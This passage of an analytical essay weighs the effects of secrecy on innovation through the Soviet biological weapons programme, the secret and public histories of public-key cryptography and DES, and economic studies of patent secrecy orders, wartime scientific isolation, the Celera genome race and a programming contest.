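Rivalry did further harm. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a published exchange about the book, describes how branches of the armed forces competed with each other for authority and resources, as did individual scientists. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wrote there that some institute directors innovated despite the system, but that fragmentation kept their advances from reaching the other institutes.

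Fear distorted the information that people did share. KGB officers and Communist Party representatives worked in every facility and reported on progress. Some scientists falsified results to protect themselves or their projects, and others carried out orders they knew would fail. In Kantrowitz's account of a secret project, insiders lack critics to find their mistakes, whereas these scientists had found the mistakes and did not dare to report them.

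According to Nolan, success rates rose when the government let scientists communicate more freely. This is some of the best evidence that compartmentalisation held the programme back, because the country, institutes and political system stayed the same. But officials relaxed the rules when they badly wanted a particular innovation or more output, so the favoured projects probably also got more money and attention, which would have helped them under any rules.

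### The American, Iraqi and Aum Shinrikyo programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts a programme as successful only if it produced a working weapon able to cause mass casualties. Only the United States and the Soviet Union met that standard.

| Programme | Duration | Estimated cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | $35 billion | Working weapons, but none based on genetic engineering |
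| United States | 27 years | $700 million | Working weapons that did not meet military needs |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | No working weapon |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | $10 million | Failed before reaching the weapon stage |

The American programme was at first so heavily classified that it had problems like those of the Soviet one. Later its scientists could talk widely with one another and with academics, which Nolan reports helped them to learn, criticise and adapt. Yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley titled her chapter on the programme "scientific progress, operational failure". About a dozen agencies shared the decisions and disagreed about the goals. The programme had nobody like General Groves, who kept political leaders informed and defended the budget of the Manhattan Project,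 so work repeatedly stopped and started. The scientists' freedom to discuss their research also could not make the armed forces want the results.

Iraq started with a reasonably strong group of scientists, but the regime replaced many of them with loyal members of the ruling Ba'ath Party, and those who stayed worked under threat of violence. The programme had only about a hundred people, so it had few experts to spare. Secrecy made the shortage worse, but a government that dismisses its best scientists would probably have failed without secrecy too.

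Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had money but staffed its biological work mostly with novices. It moved the work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security and lost some of the practical knowledge its members had built up. The cult did make a nerve agent, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites a study of the cult which suggests that biological weapons require more tacit knowledge than chemical ones, because trained chemists may be able to work from documents. Other scholars reply that tacit knowledge matters in every science. Still, the cult did much better in chemistry than in biology under the same leader and security rules, so secrecy alone cannot explain its biological failure.

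South Africa's programme had problems that political interference cannot explain. Its director, Wouter Basson, was completely free of political and military control, and according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley he used that freedom for personal gain. His scientists worked without a KGB officer watching them, but also without any outside critic of the programme.

In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, the political scientist Jacques Hymans raised a serious difficulty for her account. She had described the Soviet programme's structure as the opposite of what the efficient use of knowledge requires, which left unexplained how the programme achieved anything. Hymans suggested that its enormous size and fragmentation may have helped by letting scientists avoid some of Moscow's interference, while Iraqi scientists could not avoid Saddam Hussein's.

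Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous and that good directors and the country's earlier expertise explained the successes. Her reply does not fully answer the objection. If able directors could sometimes work around the centre, a looser structure may have given them room to do so, even though it also kept their results from spreading. Fragmentation could have protected good work in some institutes while making the whole programme wasteful.

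### What the Soviet programme achieved

Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe the Soviet biological weapons programme as the largest and longest of its kind. Zilinskas lists nine agents that Soviet scientists had turned into weapons before 1972. His list for the later, expanded programme has fifteen, including seven from the earlier list. He also says the later programme used genetic engineering to alter organisms for military purposes.

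Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that the programme built a variety of weapons from naturally occurring agents and made important scientific discoveries, some of them useful in medicine. She denies that its genetic engineering, the main purpose of the expansion, ever produced a weapon. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as success. A historian of research would count an altered organism in a laboratory as an achievement, but she would not, because it is not a weapon. Joseph and Poznansky similarly do not count an excellent prototype as an innovation until someone fields it.

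The surviving evidence does not establish how much the Soviet programme achieved. Carus observes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas could describe only two actual weapons, one of them apparently based on an American design from the 1950s. He finds it hard to believe that such a massive programme produced so little. It may have produced more than outsiders know, since nearly all their information comes from people who worked for Biopreparat. The officers who ran the military side have admitted nothing, and their records remain classified.

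This gap may make secrecy look more harmful than it was. Biopreparat, the newer part of the programme, had inexperienced staff and the most ambitious goals, while the army's institutes had decades of practice and may have done better. Former employees also have a motive to blame the KGB for failures that were partly their own, but military scientists who believed in their work would have had reason to exaggerate its success.

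### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The authorities blamed tainted meat. The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* reports that Ken Alibek, later one of the programme's most senior scientists, was told of about 105 deaths, but the toll is still disputed. Hymans thinks tens of thousands might have died if the wind had been blowing towards the city.

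Secrecy probably increased the danger. A story about bad meat misleads residents and doctors about the source, and an organisation that denies an accident cannot easily warn its other institutes about the cause. Ordinary citizens faced this added danger, which would not appear in any comparison of how fast each side's research progressed.

The cover story lasted more than a decade. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the accident in the early 1990s and let in foreign investigators, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, whose findings supported a leak from the facility. Some Russian officials still attribute the outbreak to contaminated meat.

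Defectors exposed the programme as a whole. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, fled to Britain in 1989 and described an effort about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Alibek confirmed his account after moving to the United States in 1992. That year Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention, and he ordered the offensive work to stop. Russia promised Britain and the United States access to its military biological institutes, but never gave it. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has again denied that an offensive programme existed.

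The programme's true scale stayed hidden for about 18 years, although the Seitz task force had thought classified information unlikely to stay secure for even five. But the task force was thinking of technical information that a rival might steal or work out independently. After 1969, the United States was no longer working on the same problems, so it had fewer chances to discover what the Soviet Union knew. The Soviet government also had an unusually strong reason for secrecy, because discovery would prove that it had broken a treaty.

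### Crippled by secrecy or running unopposed

The Soviet Union ended the Cold War far ahead of the United States in biological weapons. The American withdrawal is enough to explain that lead. Officials in Washington had decided that the weapons were not militarily useful and stopped spending on offensive work, so even a Soviet programme that wasted most of its money would have pulled ahead.

The years before 1969 are more informative because both countries were then developing biological weapons, and both worked in secret. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the Soviet Union a head start of 20 years, or about 15 if one counts from the Soviet decree of 1928 to the start of offensive work at Fort Detrick. She judges that the two countries had achieved similar results by the 1960s. If they drew level in 1965, the Americans had taken 22 years and the Soviet Union 37. Her figures also imply that the Soviet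 Union spent about 22 times as much per year over the life of each programme, although most of the Soviet expansion came after the Americans had stopped.

The American programme allowed its scientists much more contact with one another, and this probably contributed to its faster progress. But the Americans also had British and Canadian partners and could recruit from healthy universities. Stalin's police arrested many Soviet microbiologists in the late 1930s, including the founder of the weapons programme, and made some of them work in prison laboratories. Lysenko then cut the survivors off from modern genetics. Nobody can say how far the Soviet programme would have lagged if it had been just as secretive but had escaped the purges and Lysenko.

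After 1972, the Soviet programme attempted much harder work, but its scientists were only beginning to learn the necessary biology. Carus writes that they lacked the required skills at the end of the 1960s. Some failures were therefore likely under any system. In the same two decades, Western civilian biologists progressed from the first recombinant DNA experiments to the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying genetic material that became a basic tool of biotechnology. Soviet scientists remained behind even though they could read the published papers, just as Soviet engineers could read IBM's manuals.

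Western biology had companies, patients and far more trained geneticists as well as journals, so its success does not show how much publication helped. A better test would compare the secret Soviet institutes with Soviet civilian ones doing similar research, since both inherited the damage from Lysenko and depended on central planning. If the civilian institutes achieved more with similar money and staff, secrecy would be the most likely reason. The comparison would have to allow for overlap, because five institutes of the Academy of Sciences also took part in the classified work.

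The evidence is enough to conclude that extreme compartmentalisation wasted Soviet talent, but not that it was the main reason for the programme's failures. The evidence also concerns how knowledge flowed inside the programme. Letting Vector's staff visit other weapons institutes would have eased the problem without requiring the programme to publish anything.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that although the convention had no inspectors, it made the Soviet and Iraqi programmes slower and more expensive by forcing them to hide. In the same roundtable, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery asked whether other countries should therefore let such programmes waste their resources. She answered that American intelligence had a poor record of judging them, and that work which fails in one setting may succeed in another.

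## Secret and public research in cryptography

Codemaking agencies have had open rivals for decades, whereas the biological weapons institutes never had any. The American National Security Agency (NSA) dates from 1952, and the predecessor of Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) from 1919. Both design ciphers for their own governments and break those of others, and both have always worked in secret. From the mid-1970s, researchers in universities and companies studied many of the same problems and published their results. If secrecy steadily corrupts an organisation, as Kantrowitz argued and Lewis doubted, agencies this old should have been falling behind the public researchers.

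### How public-key encryption works

A cipher scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. In a traditional cipher, the sender and recipient need the same key, so somebody has to deliver it safely before they can use the cipher. A network of 1,000 users needs 499,500 keys if every pair has its own.

Public-key encryption gives each user two linked keys. Anyone can scramble a message with the recipient's public key, but only the matching private key can unscramble it. The best-known version, RSA, works because multiplying two prime numbers is easy but recovering them from a very large product is hard.

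Suppose the recipient picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with an exponent, 3. To send the message 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the original message. The private exponent 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can also find the 7, so real keys use primes of 100 digits or more.

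A related method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, lets two people agree on a secret number over a tapped line. They start from two public numbers, say 2 and 11. One person secretly picks 3 and sends 2³ = 8. The other secretly picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16 and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 5. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power and takes the remainder after dividing by 11. The first computes 5³ and the second 8⁴, and both get 4, which they can use as the key to an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper sees 2, 11, 8 and 5, but would need far too long to work out the secret powers if the numbers were large enough.

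### The same discovery in secret and in public

In the 1960s, managing keys was difficult for the armed forces, and everyone at GCHQ thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, recalled that he changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. In the proposed scheme, the recipient of a call would add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The caller needed no key, because the recipient took part in the scrambling.

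One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encryption could work this way, and within minutes proved that it could in principle. He imagined three look-up tables. The recipient uses the first to turn a secret number into a public one. The sender uses the second to combine that public number with the message, and the recipient uses the third with the secret number to recover the message. All three tables can be public if they are so large and irregular that nobody can work backwards. Ellis admitted that his number theory was weak, so he left colleagues to find a practical version.

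| | Secret GCHQ paper | Public paper | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea of public-key encryption | James Ellis, January 1970 | Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, June 1976 | 6.4 years |
| The method now called RSA | Clifford Cocks, November 1973 | Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years |
| Diffie–Hellman key exchange | Malcolm Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

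Williamson had thought of his method well before he wrote it up, so the last lead was longer than the write-up date implies. He had also described a clumsier scheme in January 1974. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that GCHQ revealed all this only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died, and that Diffie accepted the claim to parallel invention.

GCHQ was first each time, but public researchers moved faster once they had the idea. GCHQ took 46 months to go from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while public researchers took 10 months to go from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. Publication probably helped, since it brought the problem to three people at another university. But this is a single comparison, and Ellis may have had fewer colleagues free to work on a problem that looked impossible.

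The agencies also underrated the outsiders. Bomgardner, in *Non-Secret Encryption*, reports that Ellis wrote in July 1976 that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept practical. The two solved the problem a month later. That October, an NSA memorandum concluded that the secret was out.

Public researchers put the invention to wide use. Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014) reports that 7,000 people wrote to MIT for a copy of the RSA report, and that the two public methods later protected online banking and shopping. The NSA later adopted RSA for a secure telephone, the STU-III, according to Johnson's internal NSA history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998). Ellis deliberately left any applications at GCHQ out of his account, so outsiders cannot say how much the agency used its own discovery. Secrecy was one reason the discovery did not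 spread from GCHQ. Another was that the agency's job was to protect the government, not to sell security to banks.

### The attack that IBM and the NSA kept quiet

In 1971, Lloyds Bank asked IBM how to protect messages from its cash machines. The resulting cipher became the US government's Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. DES scrambles data in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and feeds the result through eight tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four.

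Differential cryptanalysis attacks such a cipher by comparing pairs of messages. The mixing step is an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. If *a* and *b* are two inputs and *k* is the key, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

The key cancels out of the difference between two messages, so an attacker who chooses that difference knows the difference entering an S-box. A perfectly even S-box would spread the 32 possible input pairs with that difference over the 16 possible output differences, two pairs to each. Real S-boxes are less even, and in one DES S-box, a certain input difference produces the same output difference for 8 of the 32 pairs. The attacker chains such likely steps through the rounds and looks for a pair of encrypted messages with the predicted final difference, which reveals information about the key.

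IBM's designers knew this by 1974 and called it the "T attack", as Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed. He had been one of them. They allowed no output difference to occur for more than 8 of the 32 pairs, and they wired the S-boxes together so that a small difference would quickly spread to many of them. They then chose tables that weakened the most promising line of attack, which succeeds with a probability of 35/8192 for every two rounds. An attacker has to get through about 12 rounds this way, and the chance of doing so is

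(35/8192)⁶ ≈ 1 in 160 trillion.

The attacker would therefore have to get the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which would take five years at a million a second.

Some of the ideas behind the attack appeared in public in 1988. Two years later, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) described it in full. The attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It was faster than trying every key for versions of up to 15 rounds, but not for the full 16-round cipher. The secret lead had lasted 14 to 16 years, although the Seitz task force had thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for even five.

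The NSA also had this knowledge, but nobody outside the agency can say since when. According to a report published by NIST, the American standards agency, a designer explained at a 1977 workshop that IBM had developed its criteria independently but that some matched classified ones. IBM withheld the criteria after talks with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed a method that works against many ciphers and reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

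Because the S-boxes were unexplained, many people suspected that they hid a trapdoor through which the NSA could read messages. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) found no tampering with the design, but the suspicion lasted until the 1990s. The secrecy also left designers elsewhere building ciphers without knowing about the attack. FEAL, from the Japanese company NTT, was one of the first ciphers broken by it.

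### Flaws that public researchers found

The trapdoor theory was wrong, but the critics had a better case about key length. The NSA wanted 48 bits instead of IBM's 64, and the two settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so going from 64 to 56 made exhaustive search 256 times easier. Hellman and others warned in 1976 that a machine costing roughly $10 million could try every key. The Senate committee reported that most scientists it consulted thought DES safe for at least five to ten years, and they were right. Schneier recounts in *The Legacy of DES* that a machine costing $220,000 found a DES key in a few days in 1998.

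The NSA used its secret knowledge to make the S-boxes stronger than the public could have made them at the time, but it also wanted to read other countries' messages, which led to a shorter key. Because the short key was deliberate, it is not an example of secrecy protecting an error. Outside critics could see the weakness but had no power to change the standard.

Public researchers may also have found an attack that the secret designers had missed. In the early 1990s, Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi developed linear cryptanalysis, which needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis and works with any messages, not just chosen ones. Coppersmith described a stronger rule for S-boxes that would have given better protection, but as far as he could recall, the team had not used it. Even so, he judged that trying every key was easier than either attack.

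An NSA cryptographer had heard Matsui speak at the Eurocrypt conference in 1992 and treated his attack on FEAL as one more in a popular series. Reviewing the conference in *CRYPTOLOG 126* (1994), an internal NSA newsletter, the cryptographer found "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us (this is good news!)". The cryptographer also saw no reason to think that a new partial attack on MD5, a function used to detect changes to a file, would extend to the full function. Much stronger attacks on such functions followed within years. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, commenting on Aaronson's *What does the NSA think of academic cryptographers*, took the passage on MD5 as a sign that the agency had not foreseen them. But Aaronson warned that the review was one opinionated person's grumbling, and other NSA staff may have known more.

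When the US government needed a successor to DES in 1997, it held an open competition. The mathematician Susan Landau describes how rival cryptographers found a flaw in Magenta, the German telephone company's entry, during the first public meeting. A secret team could have found the same flaw, but the open competition gave rivals access to the design and a strong motive to break it.

### Inman's case for restraint and Kantrowitz's reply

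Admiral Bobby Inman became director of the NSA in July 1977. That month Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee acting on his own, warned the publisher of Hellman's papers that printing such work might break arms-export law. Hellman went ahead with a conference talk that October. He also presented his two students' papers for them, because Stanford's lawyer thought a prosecution would be harder on a student than on a tenured professor.

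Inman objected that open research would show other countries that their codes were insecure and might give them codes that even the NSA could not break. He first sought a law under which a board could block publication for up to five years, with prison for offenders, but the proposal made no progress in Congress. Some of his codebreakers preferred to do nothing, because a public argument would itself alert foreign governments. In January 1979, in the first public speech by an NSA director, Inman asked academics to help find a compromise. This led to a voluntary scheme in which researchers showed papers to a review board before publication, and the board asked for very few changes.

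Kantrowitz thought Inman's objection was also an argument for open research. If a handful of mathematicians without access to secrets could discover what other countries' best secret agencies had missed, they might also discover what the NSA had missed. Open research would then give America early warning that an enemy could read its messages. Kantrowitz added that secret bureaucracies had often been disastrously overconfident about their own codes.

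His reply shows that publication warns both sides, but not that both gain equally. Suppose public researchers find ten weaknesses in a year, and the NSA already knew nine of them while a rival agency knew two. The NSA then learns of one weakness and the rival learns of eight, so Inman's argument is stronger if only government codes matter. But American banks and companies did not have the NSA's knowledge, so all ten weaknesses would be new to them. Differential cryptanalysis fits this example, because the NSA already knew about it when it was published and almost no one else did.

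Some of what Inman feared happened. In a 1985 speech, printed in NSA's *CRYPTOLOG* (1991), the agency's deputy director said that some targets were taking more care with their communications, probably partly because of the new public interest. But Inman told Stanford Magazine that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he expected, so the damage was also smaller than he expected. After thieves stole parts of the F-35 fighter's design, he said that if he faced the choice again, he would want to know how quickly public cryptography could protect companies' secrets.

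### Whether the agencies declined

GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography is strong evidence that secret organisations do not inevitably decay. Kantrowitz expected secrecy to do most harm to really new ideas, yet GCHQ had worked in secret for half a century when it produced one of the most original ideas in the history of cryptography. The NSA was over 20 years old when it and IBM were ahead of public researchers in differential cryptanalysis.

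Sharing work internally may have protected GCHQ and the NSA from some of the drawbacks of secrecy. Ellis wrote that cryptographers worked in closed communities large enough for colleagues to check one another's work. The NSA's professional societies let analysts attend any talk they were cleared for, and few scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme had such access to colleagues' work. The two agencies also shared knowledge with each other, and the NSA's 1976 memorandum drew on Williamson's top-secret paper.

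Insiders saw no general decline either. In 1979, an outside panel cleared to study one of the NSA's main codebreaking groups judged the group's work to be at an all-time peak, although it worried about shrinking resources and the retirement of important staff. In 1985, the deputy director called the state of codebreaking "exceedingly good", but he reported that some managers thought the agency was relying on past research and doing too little for the future, a view he only partly shared. If they were right, good results could have continued for years after the agency's research weakened. The number of codebreakers had also been growing quickly, which could have hidden a fall in what each achieved.

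On this record, even old secret agencies can lead a field for years. Public researchers did better at getting inventions used and at exposing weaknesses that the agencies had missed or preferred to leave alone. Trust was part of the reason. An official recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) that the NSA decided early not to submit its own cipher for DES because it expected few people to trust it.

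The record is incomplete, and the gaps could favour either side. Outsiders learned of both big secret leads only after public researchers had caught up, so any lead that an agency still holds is missing from the record. Agencies also have little reason to announce that a published result surprised them. Inman claimed that the NSA had public-key cryptography a decade before Diffie and Hellman, but he offered no proof, according to CSL's *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*. The NSA's own history of its mathematical codebreaking from 1937 to 1987 was re-released in 2025 with many passages still blacked out.

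An agency could make a fairer count possible without revealing anything now. It could keep a dated list of its discoveries and another of the public results that were new to it, and promise to release both after 30 years.

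## Measured effects of closing and opening knowledge

Most of the histories so far compare a few large programmes that differed in money, markets and politics as well as secrecy. Economists have looked for narrower comparisons between similar inventions or scientists, where a date, a border or a random draw made knowledge more accessible in some cases than in others. The best of these studies cover American patents, scientists separated by the First World War, human genes and a programming contest.

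### Secrecy orders on American patents

An inventor who obtains a patent publishes the invention in return for a temporary monopoly on it. In July 1940, Congress allowed the US Patent Office to withhold a patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. Applicants could offer the invention to the government, but they could not appeal the order. From 1941, they risked two years in prison if they disclosed the invention.

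*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) reports that the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders during World War II, about one for every 25 patent applications filed. At the peak, it sealed more than half of the applications in radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. At the end of November 1945, it cancelled nearly all the orders at once, keeping several hundred that mostly concerned atomic energy.

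A simple comparison of sealed and open patents would be misleading because officials chose to seal the more important inventions. Gross relied on the mass release instead. An application filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later inventors, the sealed patents from 1940 should have done worse, compared with open patents of the same year and field, than the sealed patents from 1945. The effect is

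(*S*₁₉₄₅ − *O*₁₉₄₅) − (*S*₁₉₄₀ − *O*₁₉₄₀),

where *S* is the share of sealed patents that at least one later patent cited, and *O* is the same share for patents that officials had reviewed but left open. Among firms without war-research contracts, the share was 6.5 percentage points lower for sealed patents than for open ones in 1940, but 6.4 points higher in 1945. The effect is therefore about 13 points.

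Patent examiners supplied most of these citations, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related, not that its inventor had read the earlier patent. The shortfall in citations was mostly among patents filed three or four years after the sealed one, and it then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented some follow-on inventions in that period, but later inventors did not permanently overlook the sealed ones.

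Firms with contracts from OSRD, the wartime research agency, showed no such loss, and Gross found no clear effect when he combined both groups. Contractors could ask permission to show a sealed invention to trustworthy partners, especially military suppliers, and they also had a government customer. If permission to share explains the difference, the result supports Lewis's case for selective disclosure, because the people best placed to use an invention could learn about it while the public could not.

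Secrecy orders also changed what firms patented. Gross estimated that a firm was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in a field in the late 1940s if the Patent Office had sealed all of the firm's wartime applications in that field than if it had sealed almost none. Most of this difference lasted until 1960, and it was largest among small firms. Some of them may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents.

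The catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont show how the orders affected sales. The 1944 and 1946 editions contained about a tenth of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents but almost none of those from sealed patents. By 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The main weakness of this evidence is that secrecy orders, besides withholding knowledge, also denied inventors a patent and often prevented sales. A firm that cannot profit from an invention for five years may abandon it even if everyone knows how it works, so publication alone might not have prevented the loss. Gross also could not estimate the effect on invention as a whole, because the fields most subject to secrecy orders were growing faster than others both before and after the war.

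The secrecy orders kept inventions out of print. New technical words from sealed patents seldom appeared in other patents or in books until 1945, when their use suddenly increased. But counting words in print cannot detect espionage, such as when Soviet spies obtained the unpublished design of the plutonium bomb.

Secrecy orders continued after the war but became much rarer. From 2005 to 2015, the Patent Office issued about one for every 5,000 applications. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes how a 1951 law let orders continue without review until President Truman's state of emergency ended in the late 1970s. Between 4,100 and 5,100 orders were in force for most of that time, and no court ever examined whether one was justified.

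One secrecy order covered a patent application for tiles that absorb radar waves. The Air Force declassified the tiles in 1970, when it faced paying about $650,000 to destroy secret scrap, but the order lasted until 1975. An automatic expiry date, like the one the Seitz task force recommended for classified documents, would have prevented such oversights.

### Scientists cut off from foreign research

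The First World War divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies until 1926, and the organisers of the international mathematics congresses of 1920 and 1924 did not invite any Germans. Before 1914, Harvard's library received a German journal of analytical chemistry about 26 days after publication. The delay rose to about 500 days in 1917 and was still 100 days in the early 1920s.

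Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, used this break to measure how much scientists depend on foreign research. They followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. After 1914, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent, relative to research from home. Citations to the enemy's pre-war research did not fall similarly. This suggests that scientists had not seen the newer papers, since scientists who refused to cite the enemy would presumably have stopped citing the older papers too.

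The researchers then compared fields that had relied on the enemy's best work with fields that had relied on work from home. Before the war, 32 per cent of American biochemists' citations to leading research were to work from the countries that became the Central camp, mostly Germany, compared with 6 per cent for American biologists. The estimates imply that after 1914, the number of papers biochemists published each year in top journals fell by 33 per cent relative to biologists. For physicists in Italy, who were among the most dependent on enemy research, the estimated fall was 55 per cent relative to a field that relied only on research from home.

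Losing access to the most-cited 1 per cent of papers reduced scientists' output about twice as much as losing access to the top 3 per cent. The most productive scientists lost far more output than the rest. In fields like American biochemistry, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination almost disappeared.

The damage also reached technology. Scientists who had relied on the enemy's research introduced fewer words that inventors later used in patents. Iaria and his co-authors listed words that were new to the titles of scientific papers and searched for them in 2.5 million American patents. One such word, "magnetron", came from a 1923 paper and later appeared in patents 9,638 times.

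The war could have reduced scientists' output in many other ways, and Iaria and colleagues checked several of them. The results held when they excluded chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas, and when they allowed for each country's war deaths. They matched the scientists to more than 6,500 obituaries and found that those who had relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. The pattern also appeared within the United States, where there was no fighting. These checks make it likely that isolation caused much of the loss.

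However, the affected scientists had still not caught up by 1930, although the boycott had ended four years earlier and German journals were arriving almost on time again. The boycott may have done lasting damage, or something else may have slowed these fields. Scientists lost journals, conferences and visits at the same time, so the estimate combines the effects of reading published papers and of personal contact, which also conveys tacit knowledge. Soviet computer engineers could read Western manuals but seldom meet the people who wrote them, so the 33 per cent figure would be a poor guide to how much publications alone helped them.

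### The Human Genome Project against Celera

The race to sequence human DNA comes closest to a direct contest between an open coalition and a secretive rival. From 1996, laboratories in the publicly funded Human Genome Project had to post each stretch of DNA on a public website within 24 hours of reading it. In May 1998, the scientist Craig Venter and his backers formed Celera, a company that planned to sequence the whole genome within three years and sell access to the data.

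| | Human Genome Project | Celera |
|---|---|---|
| Started work | 1990 | 1999 |
| Released data | Within 24 hours | Mostly in February 2001, with restrictions |
| Published a draft | February 2001 | February 2001 |
| Finished | April 2003 | Stopped after the draft |

Celera and the public Human Genome Project published their drafts at the same time, but only the public project went on to finish the sequence. Celera took about two years to produce its draft, and the public project took eleven. However, Celera could download everything the public laboratories posted, while anyone who used Celera's data had to promise not to redistribute them. Celera's speed therefore does not show how fast a secretive company could have worked alone.

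The public project's data helped Celera, but competition from Celera probably also sped up the public project, so the project's pace does not show how fast an open coalition works without a competitor. The project originally aimed to finish by 2005. After Celera entered the race, the project moved the date to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first, a change that many observers attributed to Celera.

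Even a short lead was worth a lot of money to drug companies. They paid Celera between $5 million and $15 million a year for access, although they knew all the genes would be public by 2003. Venter said they "didn't want to wait for it."

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined how Celera's restrictions affected later research. Academics could use the data freely for non-commercial work, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions applied to 1,682 genes, about 6 per cent of those now known, and ended for each gene when the public project sequenced it. Williams compared these genes with 2,851 others that the public project had sequenced in 2001.

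| By 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes from 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share of genes with a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison exaggerates the effect because the public project had sequenced some medically important genes early, leaving Celera with less promising ones. When Williams controlled for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, she estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent.

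She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the other 635, which it sequenced in 2003. Earlier interest in a gene did not predict the year it was sequenced. The extra year of restriction left scientists' knowledge of the second group's links to diseases and other traits about a year behind, even after the restriction ended. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon became similar, but this did not close the gap.

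The 20 to 30 per cent figure may overstate the loss to genetics as a whole, because scientists who avoided Celera's genes could have studied public ones instead. Williams also pointed out that if Celera's entry made the whole genome available sooner, society may have gained more from that than it lost through the restrictions. Anyone could look at Celera's data after February 2001, so her estimate measures the harm from restricting how people may use knowledge. Full secrecy could do more harm.

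### A contest with different disclosure rules

In the genome race, both sides knew roughly how to sequence DNA and mainly had to do more of it. Sharing results daily may work less well when nobody knows which method is best. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, tested this on TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. They asked 733 mathematicians, programmers and other scientists to improve an algorithm for a computational biology problem.

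The researchers randomly assigned participants to separate groups for two weeks. With early disclosure, everyone in a group could see and reuse each solution as soon as a competitor submitted it. With final disclosure, solutions stayed hidden until the contest ended. Participants won prizes for beating others in their own group, and the prizes totaled $18,000, according to a summary by Innovation Growth Lab.

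Early disclosure produced better solutions at lower cost. Scores rose smoothly as participants improved one another's work, and many came close to the best result. But people had less reason to work hard when a competitor could immediately copy their best idea. Innovation Growth Lab reports that more people took part when work was disclosed only at the end, and that they put in more effort, although much of it went into weak approaches.

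Early disclosure also reduced the variety of approaches, because participants converged on those that were already working. Suppose each approach to a hard problem has an independent 10 per cent chance of success. A group that tries ten approaches has a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), compared with 27 per cent for a group that tries three. Sharing early saves effort if one of the three works, but if none does, the group may miss a solution that a wider search would have found. Innovation Growth Lab therefore recommends early disclosure when an effective solution already exists, and disclosure only at the end when none does.

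This complicates Kantrowitz's view that openness helps most when a project attempts something really new. The outside critics he had in mind may well be most useful then, but researchers in a new field who see one another's half-finished work may all follow the same early success. The Manhattan Project avoided this risk by funding five methods of making bomb material at the same time, so work on the alternatives continued whatever the scientists knew about each other's progress.

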